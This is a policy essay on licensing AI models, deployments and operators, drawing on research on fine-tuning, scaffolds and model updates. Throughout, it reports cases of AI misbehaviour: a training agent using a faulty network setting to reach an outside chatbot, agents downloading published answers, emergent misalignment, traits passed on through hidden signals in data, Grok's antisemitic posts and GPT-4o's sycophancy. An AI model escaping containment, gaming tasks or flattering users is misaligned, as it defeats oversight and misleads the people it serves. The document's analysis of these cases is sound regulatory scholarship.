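An incident on 20 September showed why a regulator might want to inspect these arrangements. An agent in training found a faulty network setting and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could check that claim by timing a test stop before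 training began.

Internal deployment starts when staff use the model for ordinary work outside the isolated environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing internal deployment, the company tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would have behaved, and installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. During internal deployment, OpenAI monitors everything the model produces.

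Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. By then, OpenAI can study warnings its monitoring system raised while staff used the model. Laboratory tests could not have produced these warnings, which is a good reason to keep a final assessment before release, even if a regulator has approved earlier stages.

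The review before staff use may be the most valuable addition to a public scheme, because inspectors could test a working model before it has access to the company's live systems. But that review would not have prevented the July break-in, because the model was still in the research stage. Only an inspection of the test environment could have done so. Such an inspection would examine how well the company contains its models, so it would be closer to an operator licence than to a model certificate.

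OpenAI has also suggested linking assessments to a model's capability, in addition to its stage of development. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed capability limits. The first check would concern how well people could monitor the model. The plan would cover a powerful research model that nobody planned to release, but OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

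For now, developers make these decisions themselves. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's internal safety group could recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI has since invited METR and three other organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November. These assessors can find problems that OpenAI has missed, but a regulator with the power to approve models could also make the company wait until it had fixed them.

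## What can a deployment or operator licence catch?

A regulator could test a model for months and still not know that a bank would later let it pay invoices without a second signature. The bank makes that choice after the regulator certifies the model, and can change it without altering the model's weights.

The organisation that uses the model chooses its tools and instructions, and also decides what it may do without asking, how much work it handles and who checks the results. Suppose the bank's model misreads one invoice in a thousand. If it only drafts payments for a clerk to approve, the clerk will probably catch the mistake. If it pays ten invoices a day by itself, the bank can expect a wrong payment about every three months. At 10,000 invoices a day, the bank can expect ten wrong payments daily. A test of the model alone would give the same result for all three arrangements, because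 the error rate is the same in each.

### Judging the model and its setting together

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how general-purpose models differ from older AI. Testers of a program that only scores loan applications know what data to expect and what a good result looks like, and a second team can repeat the test. With a general-purpose model, testers have to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice questions, and the results are often a poor guide to how well the model does real work.

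The paper uses the term "framing trap" for the mistake of evaluating an AI system without the people and institutions around it. The trap is hard to avoid when evaluating a general-purpose model by itself, because the concrete harms come from the combination of model and setting. The same model might write a children's story unsuitable for a six-year-old, invent a precedent in a legal document, or leave a security hole in a program. A single rule for all three uses has to rely on what they share, such as the model's size or training compute. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

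Technical rules can also encourage companies to get the same result another way. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar commercial traits. According to Wang and colleagues, these crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered.

They would still allow technical rules as a last resort, if rules about use are impractical, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself. Help with biological weapons might meet those conditions. Their argument is therefore compatible with a narrow model certificate that covers a few extreme dangers.

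A government could regulate uses of AI without licensing them, for example by punishing a bank whose model makes unlawful payments. Requiring permission in advance is easier to justify where nobody can undo the harm, as with a fatal dose. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes such a permission, because organisations can now put AI into hospitals and financial markets with little more than the seller's assurance. Assessors would score a system's suitability for one deployment on risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, control and ease of audit. A regulator should be careful about adding those scores together, since excellent records would not make up for letting a system spend without limit.

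### Four systems in one hospital

A deployment review can also find problems that arise between products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for surgical patients. Each has an assessed purpose and works acceptably by itself:

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
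|---|---|---|
| Risk scorer | Estimates the risk of death or serious complications within 30 days | Nothing |
| Anaesthetic adviser | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | The patient's risk score |
| Ward monitor | Warns staff if a patient's condition worsens afterwards | The patient's risk class |
| Bed planner | Helps staff allocate beds and decide when patients can go home | The ward monitor's estimate that the patient will get worse |

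The ward monitor raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients. It uses looser limits for low-risk patients, because staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether.

The vendor of the risk scorer then releases a routine update that recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients. Scores for elderly people are now more accurate. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update would probably not count as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act.

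The new version might class an 82-year-old woman as low-risk when the old one would have classed her as high-risk. The ward monitor would then apply its looser limits to her and wait longer before calling a nurse. This may be safe if the new score is right, but the monitor's maker tested those limits on patients whom the old version had classed as low-risk, and the low-risk class now contains different people. The monitor may miss more emergencies even though its own code has not changed. The bed planner relies on the monitor, so it may also suggest sending some patients home too soon.

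The four vendors may have done nothing wrong, and their four separate certificates could all remain valid. The maker of the risk scorer improved its product and may not know that the hospital connected it to a ward monitor.

A deployment licence could require the hospital to keep a map of which systems feed which others, and to test the whole chain before it installs an update. The test need not be expensive. The hospital could run both versions of the risk scorer on last year's records, count how many patients move to a different risk class, and check whether the monitor would still have caught those who later became seriously ill.

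According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on AI agent safety, draft EU guidance would treat AI systems linked in one use as a single high-risk system. A review would then cover the whole chain, but someone would still have to be responsible for it, and CERRE finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the operator that connects their products. The hospital is the obvious candidate to hold the licence, since it may be the only party that knows about all four.

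### Too many uses to inspect

Few regulators could examine every deployment this closely. If a country had 500,000 deployments and each review took two inspectors one week, the regulator would need more than 20,000 inspectors to finish within a year. Many of the deployments would have changed by then.

Broad rules on use can also cover trivial activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were considering until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill required only paperwork, whereas a licence would also have made the business wait for approval.

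Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such costs would discourage companies from adopting AI and leave the decision to senior managers, even though new technologies usually spread through local experiments. They also doubt that ordinary businesses could answer the technical questions, some of which might be too hard even for expert researchers.

Companies already face a similar problem when they approve agents internally. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a new system will do, and nobody can write one for an agent with a broad job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that many agents never leave the experimental stage because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until a conventional assessment can cover what it does. This works for narrow procedures, but it rules out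 the general "digital worker" that many companies want.

The paper suggests that an agent could instead submit its plans for approval, one at a time. But an employee who submits a misleading plan can be fired, and there is no equivalent way to hold an agent to account.

### Assistants with no declared purpose

A deployment licence has to specify a use, but companies often buy AI without a particular use in mind. CERRE compares two employers. One builds a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs, which is plainly a high-risk use under EU law. The other gives all its staff a general assistant. Its personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare applicants' skills. The second employer's managers never decided to use high-risk AI, and it is much less clear whether the company is doing so.

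Universities have the same difficulty when lecturers use an AI assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. CERRE, whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. The companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the examples are realistic.

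The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with this by looking at how the seller describes its product. If the seller presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may set a high bar for their sellers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the clarity.

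The draft is not binding. It gives sellers a reason to describe their products consistently, but an assistant that can summarise a CV will still be able to rank one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that companies selling agents start from how customers will use them and what other uses are reasonably foreseeable.

Agents make this harder because they can enter a regulated area by themselves. For example, a manager might tell an agent to "sort out the vacancy in accounts by Friday". The agent finds the applications in a shared mailbox, ranks them and invites three people to an interview. The company is now using AI for recruitment, although nobody decided to. CERRE notes that the EU's rule on changed purposes fits this case badly because it assumes a deliberate decision.

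A regulator could license an agent's permissions instead of its purpose. Nobody can list everything a general agent might be asked to do, but a company can list the files it can read, the accounts it can pay from and the people it can email. An agent with no access to job applications cannot rank them, even if a manager asks it to. But each restriction also makes the agent less useful.

### What users cannot see, or will not ask permission for

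The EU's AI Act requires developers to give information to their business customers, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that this information is generic. A hospital may learn how the developer tested the model without learning whether the model confuses two drugs with similar names. According to CERRE, a developer that sells API access to thousands of customers may in turn find it impossible to monitor everything they do with the model.

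Some flaws also begin in training, which a hospital or bank doesn't control. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users can do little to detect a model's tendency to deceive, and that it makes no sense to rely on them to manage a model that might defraud or blackmail them. A deployment licence can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a payment cap, which works whether or not the model is honest. But the flaw remains in the model that every other customer uses.

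Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows the same limit. The data protection authority imposed it over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training, and the service returned after OpenAI added new disclosures. But Sun and colleagues observe that the restrictions applied to the service, while the data might already have been embedded in the model.

The hobbyist from the earlier example is the hardest case, because a private person with a downloaded model has no reason to apply for a licence. A government could restrict possession of powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international cooperation.

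Some protection may be possible later in what Wang and colleagues call the "risk chain", the series of steps between a bad intention and harm. A person who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills. Governments can screen orders for dangerous biological material and license the people who handle it, whichever AI model the person used. AI could weaken these barriers, for example by finding a method that uses unregulated materials. They also offer much less protection against cyberattacks, because a hobbyist already has most of the equipment needed.

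### Class licences, thresholds and checks by the host

The number of deployments is an easier problem, because many deployments are alike. A regulator can issue a class licence, which sets conditions for a common use and lets any organisation that meets them go ahead without an individual review. The United States already regulates rainwater runoff from construction sites in this way. Many builders file a notice under a general permit and follow its rules, and only unusual sites need their own permit.

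A regulator could combine class licences with thresholds based on risk. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends more evidence and oversight as the risk of a deployment rises. Its low-risk tier may need only a light self-assessment, while the moderate tier relies on standard tests and automated monitoring. Applied to licensing, the tiers might look like this:

| Deployment | Possible requirement | Reason |
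|---|---|---|
| Office staff draft letters with an assistant | Self-assessment, with no licence | A person reads each letter before sending it |
| A bank's agent pays routine invoices, with a cap on each payment and a daily limit | Class licence | Many banks want the same thing and can follow the same conditions |
| A hospital connects four systems that affect surgery | Individual licence | The main danger comes from this hospital's particular combination |

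Scale should count as well, because even a rare error will happen often if an agent handles enough work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, mentions the number of users as one possible test for deciding which models to regulate. The same test could apply to deployments, so a bank might need an individual licence once its agent served a million customers.

Thresholds have two weaknesses. Organisations would mostly classify themselves, so the regulator would have to check a sample and punish those that chose too low a tier. Thresholds could also miss a risk that many small users share. If 5,000 small firms used the same bookkeeping agent, each might fall below the threshold, yet a faulty update could disrupt all of them at once.

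The company that hosts the model is better placed to notice this. It knows how many customers depend on each version, and it can refuse to turn on a dangerous feature. The host might require a bank to show its licence before letting the bank's agent make payments, much as a chemical supplier may ask for a permit before selling a restricted substance.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a related system of access tiers. It objects that developers' safety frameworks and governments' compute thresholds set out what developers must do as models become more capable, but do little to specify who else may obtain those capabilities. The tiers could reuse tests that developers already run. The US government's arrangements for trusted partners also control who gets a model, but a host could check the intended use and the connected tools as well.

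A host can verify a licence number and watch for suspicious requests, but it cannot see whether a nurse has time to read the warnings. It may also compete with its customers, so a regulator should be able to overrule a host that unfairly refuses to serve one. If a company runs open weights on its own computers, no outside host can do these checks.

### Regulating the company

An operator licence can catch problems with the operator even when the model and the setting both look safe. Cruise, for example, lost its permits partly because a regulator no longer trusted what it said.

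Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue for supervising the largest AI developers, point to dangers that an inspector would not find by examining a model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method and use it to build its own model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or its managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to restrain them.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Either model might pass a test on its own. A developer might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk would depend partly on the developer's staff and other systems.

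A particularly strong argument for basing strict rules on a threshold of research spending is that a developer cannot escape them by testing less. If the rules applied only once a developer had found a dangerous ability in a model, the developer would have a good reason not to look for one.

A company-level scheme would also avoid some arguments about what counts as a new model. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training, storing or running. Between these reports, it would report major decisions, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

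Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. The mildest would only require developers to disclose information. Stricter rules might require a developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. At the strictest, the government could supervise developers like nuclear power stations, with a licence for each site, constant inspections and security clearance for staff. An operator licence would fit within this range.

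A developer might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by looking at who controls a group of companies. An attempt would also be easy to spot because so few firms work at the frontier.

The other, more serious objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year will miss many developers of dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the biggest developers would still need special rules because the newest dangers would probably appear in their models first.

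Existing laws show how weak company-level regulation can be. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York leave it optional. But according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A licensing authority could refuse a company with poor safety practices, provided it had a standard for judging them.

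A good company can still release a bad model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules within their scheme would have to apply directly to models.

### Developers and the companies that rent from them

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own model, while a hospital might rent the same model through an API. Both operate an AI service, but they control different parts of it:

| | Developer running its own service | Company renting the model |
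|---|---|---|
| Control of the model | Can retrain it, replace it or switch it off | Can change the prompt and tools, but usually not the original weights |
| Knowledge of its use | Sees requests from many customers, but little of what happens next | Knows its own staff, patients or customers |
| What a licence should test | Security of the weights, monitoring, emergency shutdown and incident reports | Staff training, limits on the model's powers, human checks and a backup plan |

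A deployment or operator licence can check for a backup plan, which is easy to overlook. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos on a Friday in June, its customers had no control over the decision. A hospital that relied on Fable to check doses would have needed another method that evening, and testing the model would not have shown whether the hospital had one.

Many companies that rent a model may not need a separate AI regulator. Banks and hospitals already have supervisors who understand their work and can inspect their records. Those supervisors could add questions about AI to their reviews, with technical help from whoever certified the model. They would be less likely than a new agency to approve a safeguard that looks sensible but that staff on a busy ward couldn't follow.

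Software firms in the middle of the chain are more likely to escape supervision. A start-up might rent a model, add its own prompts and tools, and sell the result to a hundred hospitals. Wang and colleagues note that such adapters and integrators make it unclear who is responsible, because once they have changed a model or built it into a product, it is hard to tell whose work caused a failure. The hospitals may not know which model they are using. Their licences could require a contract that names the model and guarantees notice before either the start-up or the developer makes a change.

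## How much can an approved model change?

When a hospital hears that its supplier has changed a model, it has to decide whether the old test results still count. Experiments since 2025 have found that small changes often have sizable effects, and that some changes that look large do very little.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model can make it more capable or weaken its safeguards, by accident or on purpose.

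### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers tried to train out of it.

How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

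Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to subtract any harm that fine-tuning does regardless of its content. Both copies completed 240 sentences, three times each, and another AI model scored the results. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model's secure-code copy wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code copy described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

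The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in only one. Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, which is not reassuring for a regulator concerned with the largest models.

Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect and made all 12 models in that experiment misaligned. This is partly expected, since several of the test sentences concerned harm and safety. More surprisingly, seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a general test.

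Companies can avoid much of this misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the new skill with no measurable misalignment. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide these copies for GPT-4o, but training it more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill. Stopping early worked less well for medical advice, where the misalignment appeared while the models were still learning the task.

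Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of training data containing bad answers. They then measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. On a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted, so the bad answers caused the change rather than fine-tuning itself.

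Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear link with size. Their results at both extremes need some caution. The least affected model has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning may have reached only part of it. The most affected model also became worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

They also found that a short test can miss the kind of harm that matters. Many researchers still use the original eight questions to give a tuned model a single score. Among pairs of tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. A bank that used such a test before letting a model assess loans could miss an increase in discrimination.

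Researchers chose the data in these experiments because it was bad, so ordinary financial data would be less worrying. In the 2026 paper *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, training on risky financial advice raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A bank would presumably try to keep such advice out of its training data, but it might not recognise all of it.

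*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but the results depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and some of the effect may come from quirks of the data and tests. If so, emergent misalignment is less general than the first reports suggested, but also harder to predict. A regulator could not then judge a tuned model from a description of its training data, and someone would have to test the model itself.

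### The same fine-tuning, run again

Test results for one tuned model are a poor guide to the next, even if a company repeats the training exactly. Each run begins with a random seed, a number that can determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) measured how much difference the seed makes.

Researchers trained models to detect made-up answers to questions. They combined nine base models with four amounts of training data to make 36 "recipes", and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs. They counted a run as a failure if its detector scored below 70%; guessing would score 50%.

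With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, and several of those did little better than guessing. The average was 88%, though almost no run scored close to that. Of the 27 recipes whose average score passed, 15 failed in more than 10% of runs.

If each run of a recipe fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A recipe that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of succeeding five times in a row, and that chance doesn't drop below 10% until 22 runs. A company therefore needs 22 runs without a failure before it can say with 90% confidence that no more than one run in ten will fail. To say with 99% confidence that no more than one in a hundred will fail, it needs 459.

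Even that promise covers only the data the company used. One procedure had no failures in 59 runs on the original task, but when Choi and colleagues applied it to conversations, 20 of 29 runs failed.

So a developer that has tested one tuned model can make a promise about that model, but not about every model that hospitals create by using the same fine-tuning service on their own patients' records, because each comes from a new training run on new data. Choi and colleagues looked at 300 popular or randomly chosen fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found that none had documentation of how often training failed.

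Their experiments measured accuracy on a narrow task, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the failure rates do not apply to the safety of frontier models. But Schreiber and Goldstein found three models that were misaligned in only one of two runs, which suggests that safety can also vary with the random seed.

### Distilled, merged and compressed versions

Fine-tuning is only one way to make a new version of a model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 post-training techniques by what changes, why, what data the change needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects and what type of model it suits.

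Some techniques produce a separate model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often to get similar abilities from a smaller model. Merging combines the weights of several models. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. None of the resulting models would match the certified file.

Distillation can pass on traits the developer didn't intend. In an experiment reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. An inspector reading that training data would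 have seen only harmless-looking numbers, so checking the data can't replace testing the distilled model.

Other techniques need almost no computing power. Knowledge editing rewrites particular facts stored in a model, while activation steering adjusts the signals inside a model as it runs, without changing its weights. Afdideh and colleagues note that both can substantially alter behaviour, so a rule based on the amount of extra training could miss them. In the paper on risky financial advice, steering the misaligned model towards honesty reduced its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, with no further training. This change was an improvement, but an inspector who looked only at the weights would not have noticed it.

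The taxonomy leaves out filters, moderation and human review because they constrain a model's outputs from outside. Afdideh and colleagues accept that changes to these may also matter to regulators.

### Different scaffolding and tools

Scaffolding used to make a large difference to how well a model could fix software bugs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of one set of tasks, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. On a harder set, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

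Most of these comparisons rely on a single run for each combination, although scores from ten identical runs on the same tasks can differ by up to six percentage points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, they could show that eight of the 12 differences between scaffolds were no more than five points.

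There were exceptions, and they depended on the model. The OpenCode scaffold scored eight or nine points lower than its rivals with one model, but 14 points higher than one of those rivals with another model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found a small average effect. Across 642 tasks, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. The scaffold had more effect on cost, and one model used twice as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to solve a task in one scaffold as in another.

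Replacing one good scaffold with another therefore seems to matter less than it once did. But these studies do not cover a hobbyist who moves a model from a chat window to a command line. How fully a scaffold is connected to its tasks can make a large difference. Liu and Han cite an earlier test in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers had barely connected it to the tasks and 73.4% when they had connected it fully.

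Liu and Han also found that a new permission can affect how agents do a task. In their early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published solution instead of working it out. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access. A bank that connects its agent to the web might likewise find it doing the job in a way nobody had tested.

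Small changes can also add up. *HarnessX* (2026) describes software that automatically edits scaffolds to improve them. It raised success rates in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, by 14.5% on average, with smaller gains for stronger models. But in one case, several similar edits each passed their checks and then caused a sudden 14% drop. Each edit was checked against the previous version, which hid a problem that built up over several rounds.

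### More time to think

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models gain from working longer by varying the number of tokens they could use on each task. This limit covered the text the models read, their reasoning and any second attempts.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the latest models gained a great deal in cybersecurity when given more compute. Its time horizons are stricter than METR's because a model must succeed 80% of the time instead of half. The leading models' time horizon was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and models completed it only when AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

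In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. A customer could raise the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, by changing one setting and paying more.

The gains differ by subject. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks a larger budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A larger budget would therefore probably help a hacker much more than the hospital's dose adviser.

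A score that levels off as the token budget rises can still mislead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that limits on time or the number of steps can make a model appear to have reached its ceiling. A regulator would also need to reconsider the budget stated in a certificate as tokens became cheaper. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a budget that was adequate for the last model may be too small for the next.

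### Grok's changed instructions

In July 2025, new instructions were enough to make Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praise Hitler. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added an instruction over the weekend of 4 July to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

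xAI apologised and said the cause was an update "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had been active for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that, on xAI's account, an outdated instruction had led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

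xAI had published Grok's instructions, which should have helped outsiders notice a change. But the programmer Simon Willison noted that the company blamed a different set, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it had not published.

This explanation comes from the company, which had a commercial reason to blame an instruction instead of its model. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it drew on had probably also contributed. Another model might have ignored the same instructions, so testers could learn something by giving a model bad instructions before certifying it. But they could not try every instruction a company might write later, and comparing the weights before and after the update would have shown no difference.

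### OpenAI's flattering update

Developers also retrain models that are already in use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency to please that researchers call "sycophancy".

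OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update went through several kinds of test before release:

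- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert staff tried the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- A small group of ordinary users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.

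None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but the release process did not yet include their work. The company chose to rely on the good test scores over its experts' vague doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could take both steps because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version.

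OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A regulator comparing weights would have known that the model had changed, but it might well have approved the sycophantic version if it had repeated only tests for hacking or biological weapons.

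The table compares two kinds of check. A weights check compares the model file, including any adapter, with the certified one. A deployment check examines the instructions, tools, spending limits and behaviour of the system in use.

| Change | Do the weights differ? | Computing needed | Observed effect | Which check would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a narrow task | Yes | Small compared with the original training | Broad misalignment in some models, almost none in others | Weights check finds a new file; deployment check finds the harm only if it covers unrelated subjects |
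| Repeating the same fine-tuning | Yes | The same again for each run | Some recipes failed in more than one run in ten | Weights check finds a new file; testing each result can find the failures |
| Distillation | Yes, in a separate model | Training on another model's outputs | Misalignment passed on through filtered numbers | Weights check finds a different model; only behavioural tests find the misalignment |
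| Merging or compression | Yes | Usually far less than training from scratch | Varies, so each version needs its own tests | Weights check finds a new file; deployment check can test its behaviour |
| Activation steering | No | Almost none | Misaligned answers fell from 41% to 21–24% in one experiment | Deployment check, if it covers the software running the model |
| Replacing one good scaffold with another | No | No training, though running costs may double | Often within 5 points, with exceptions of up to 14 | Deployment check |
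| Adding tools or access | No | No training | Agents with web access downloaded solutions in 71% of some trials | Deployment check |
| Allowing more tokens | No | 20 times as many tokens per task | Cyber time horizon rose from about 2 to 14 hours | Deployment check, if it records the budget |
| Changing the instructions | No | Almost none | Grok posted antisemitic remarks | Deployment check, if it covers unpublished instructions |
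| Developer's update to GPT-4o | Yes | Further training by the developer | More flattery and encouragement of risky impulses | Weights check finds a new version; deployment check finds the flattery if someone tests for it |

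## When does a modified model count as a new one?

A hospital that fine-tunes a developer's model on its own radiology reports changes the weights the developer tested. Under EU law, however, the hospital has almost certainly not made a new model. The legal criterion for a new model determines who is responsible for a change, not whether the earlier test results still hold.

### The one-third rule

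The AI Act recognises that a company may modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier takes on a provider's duties only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

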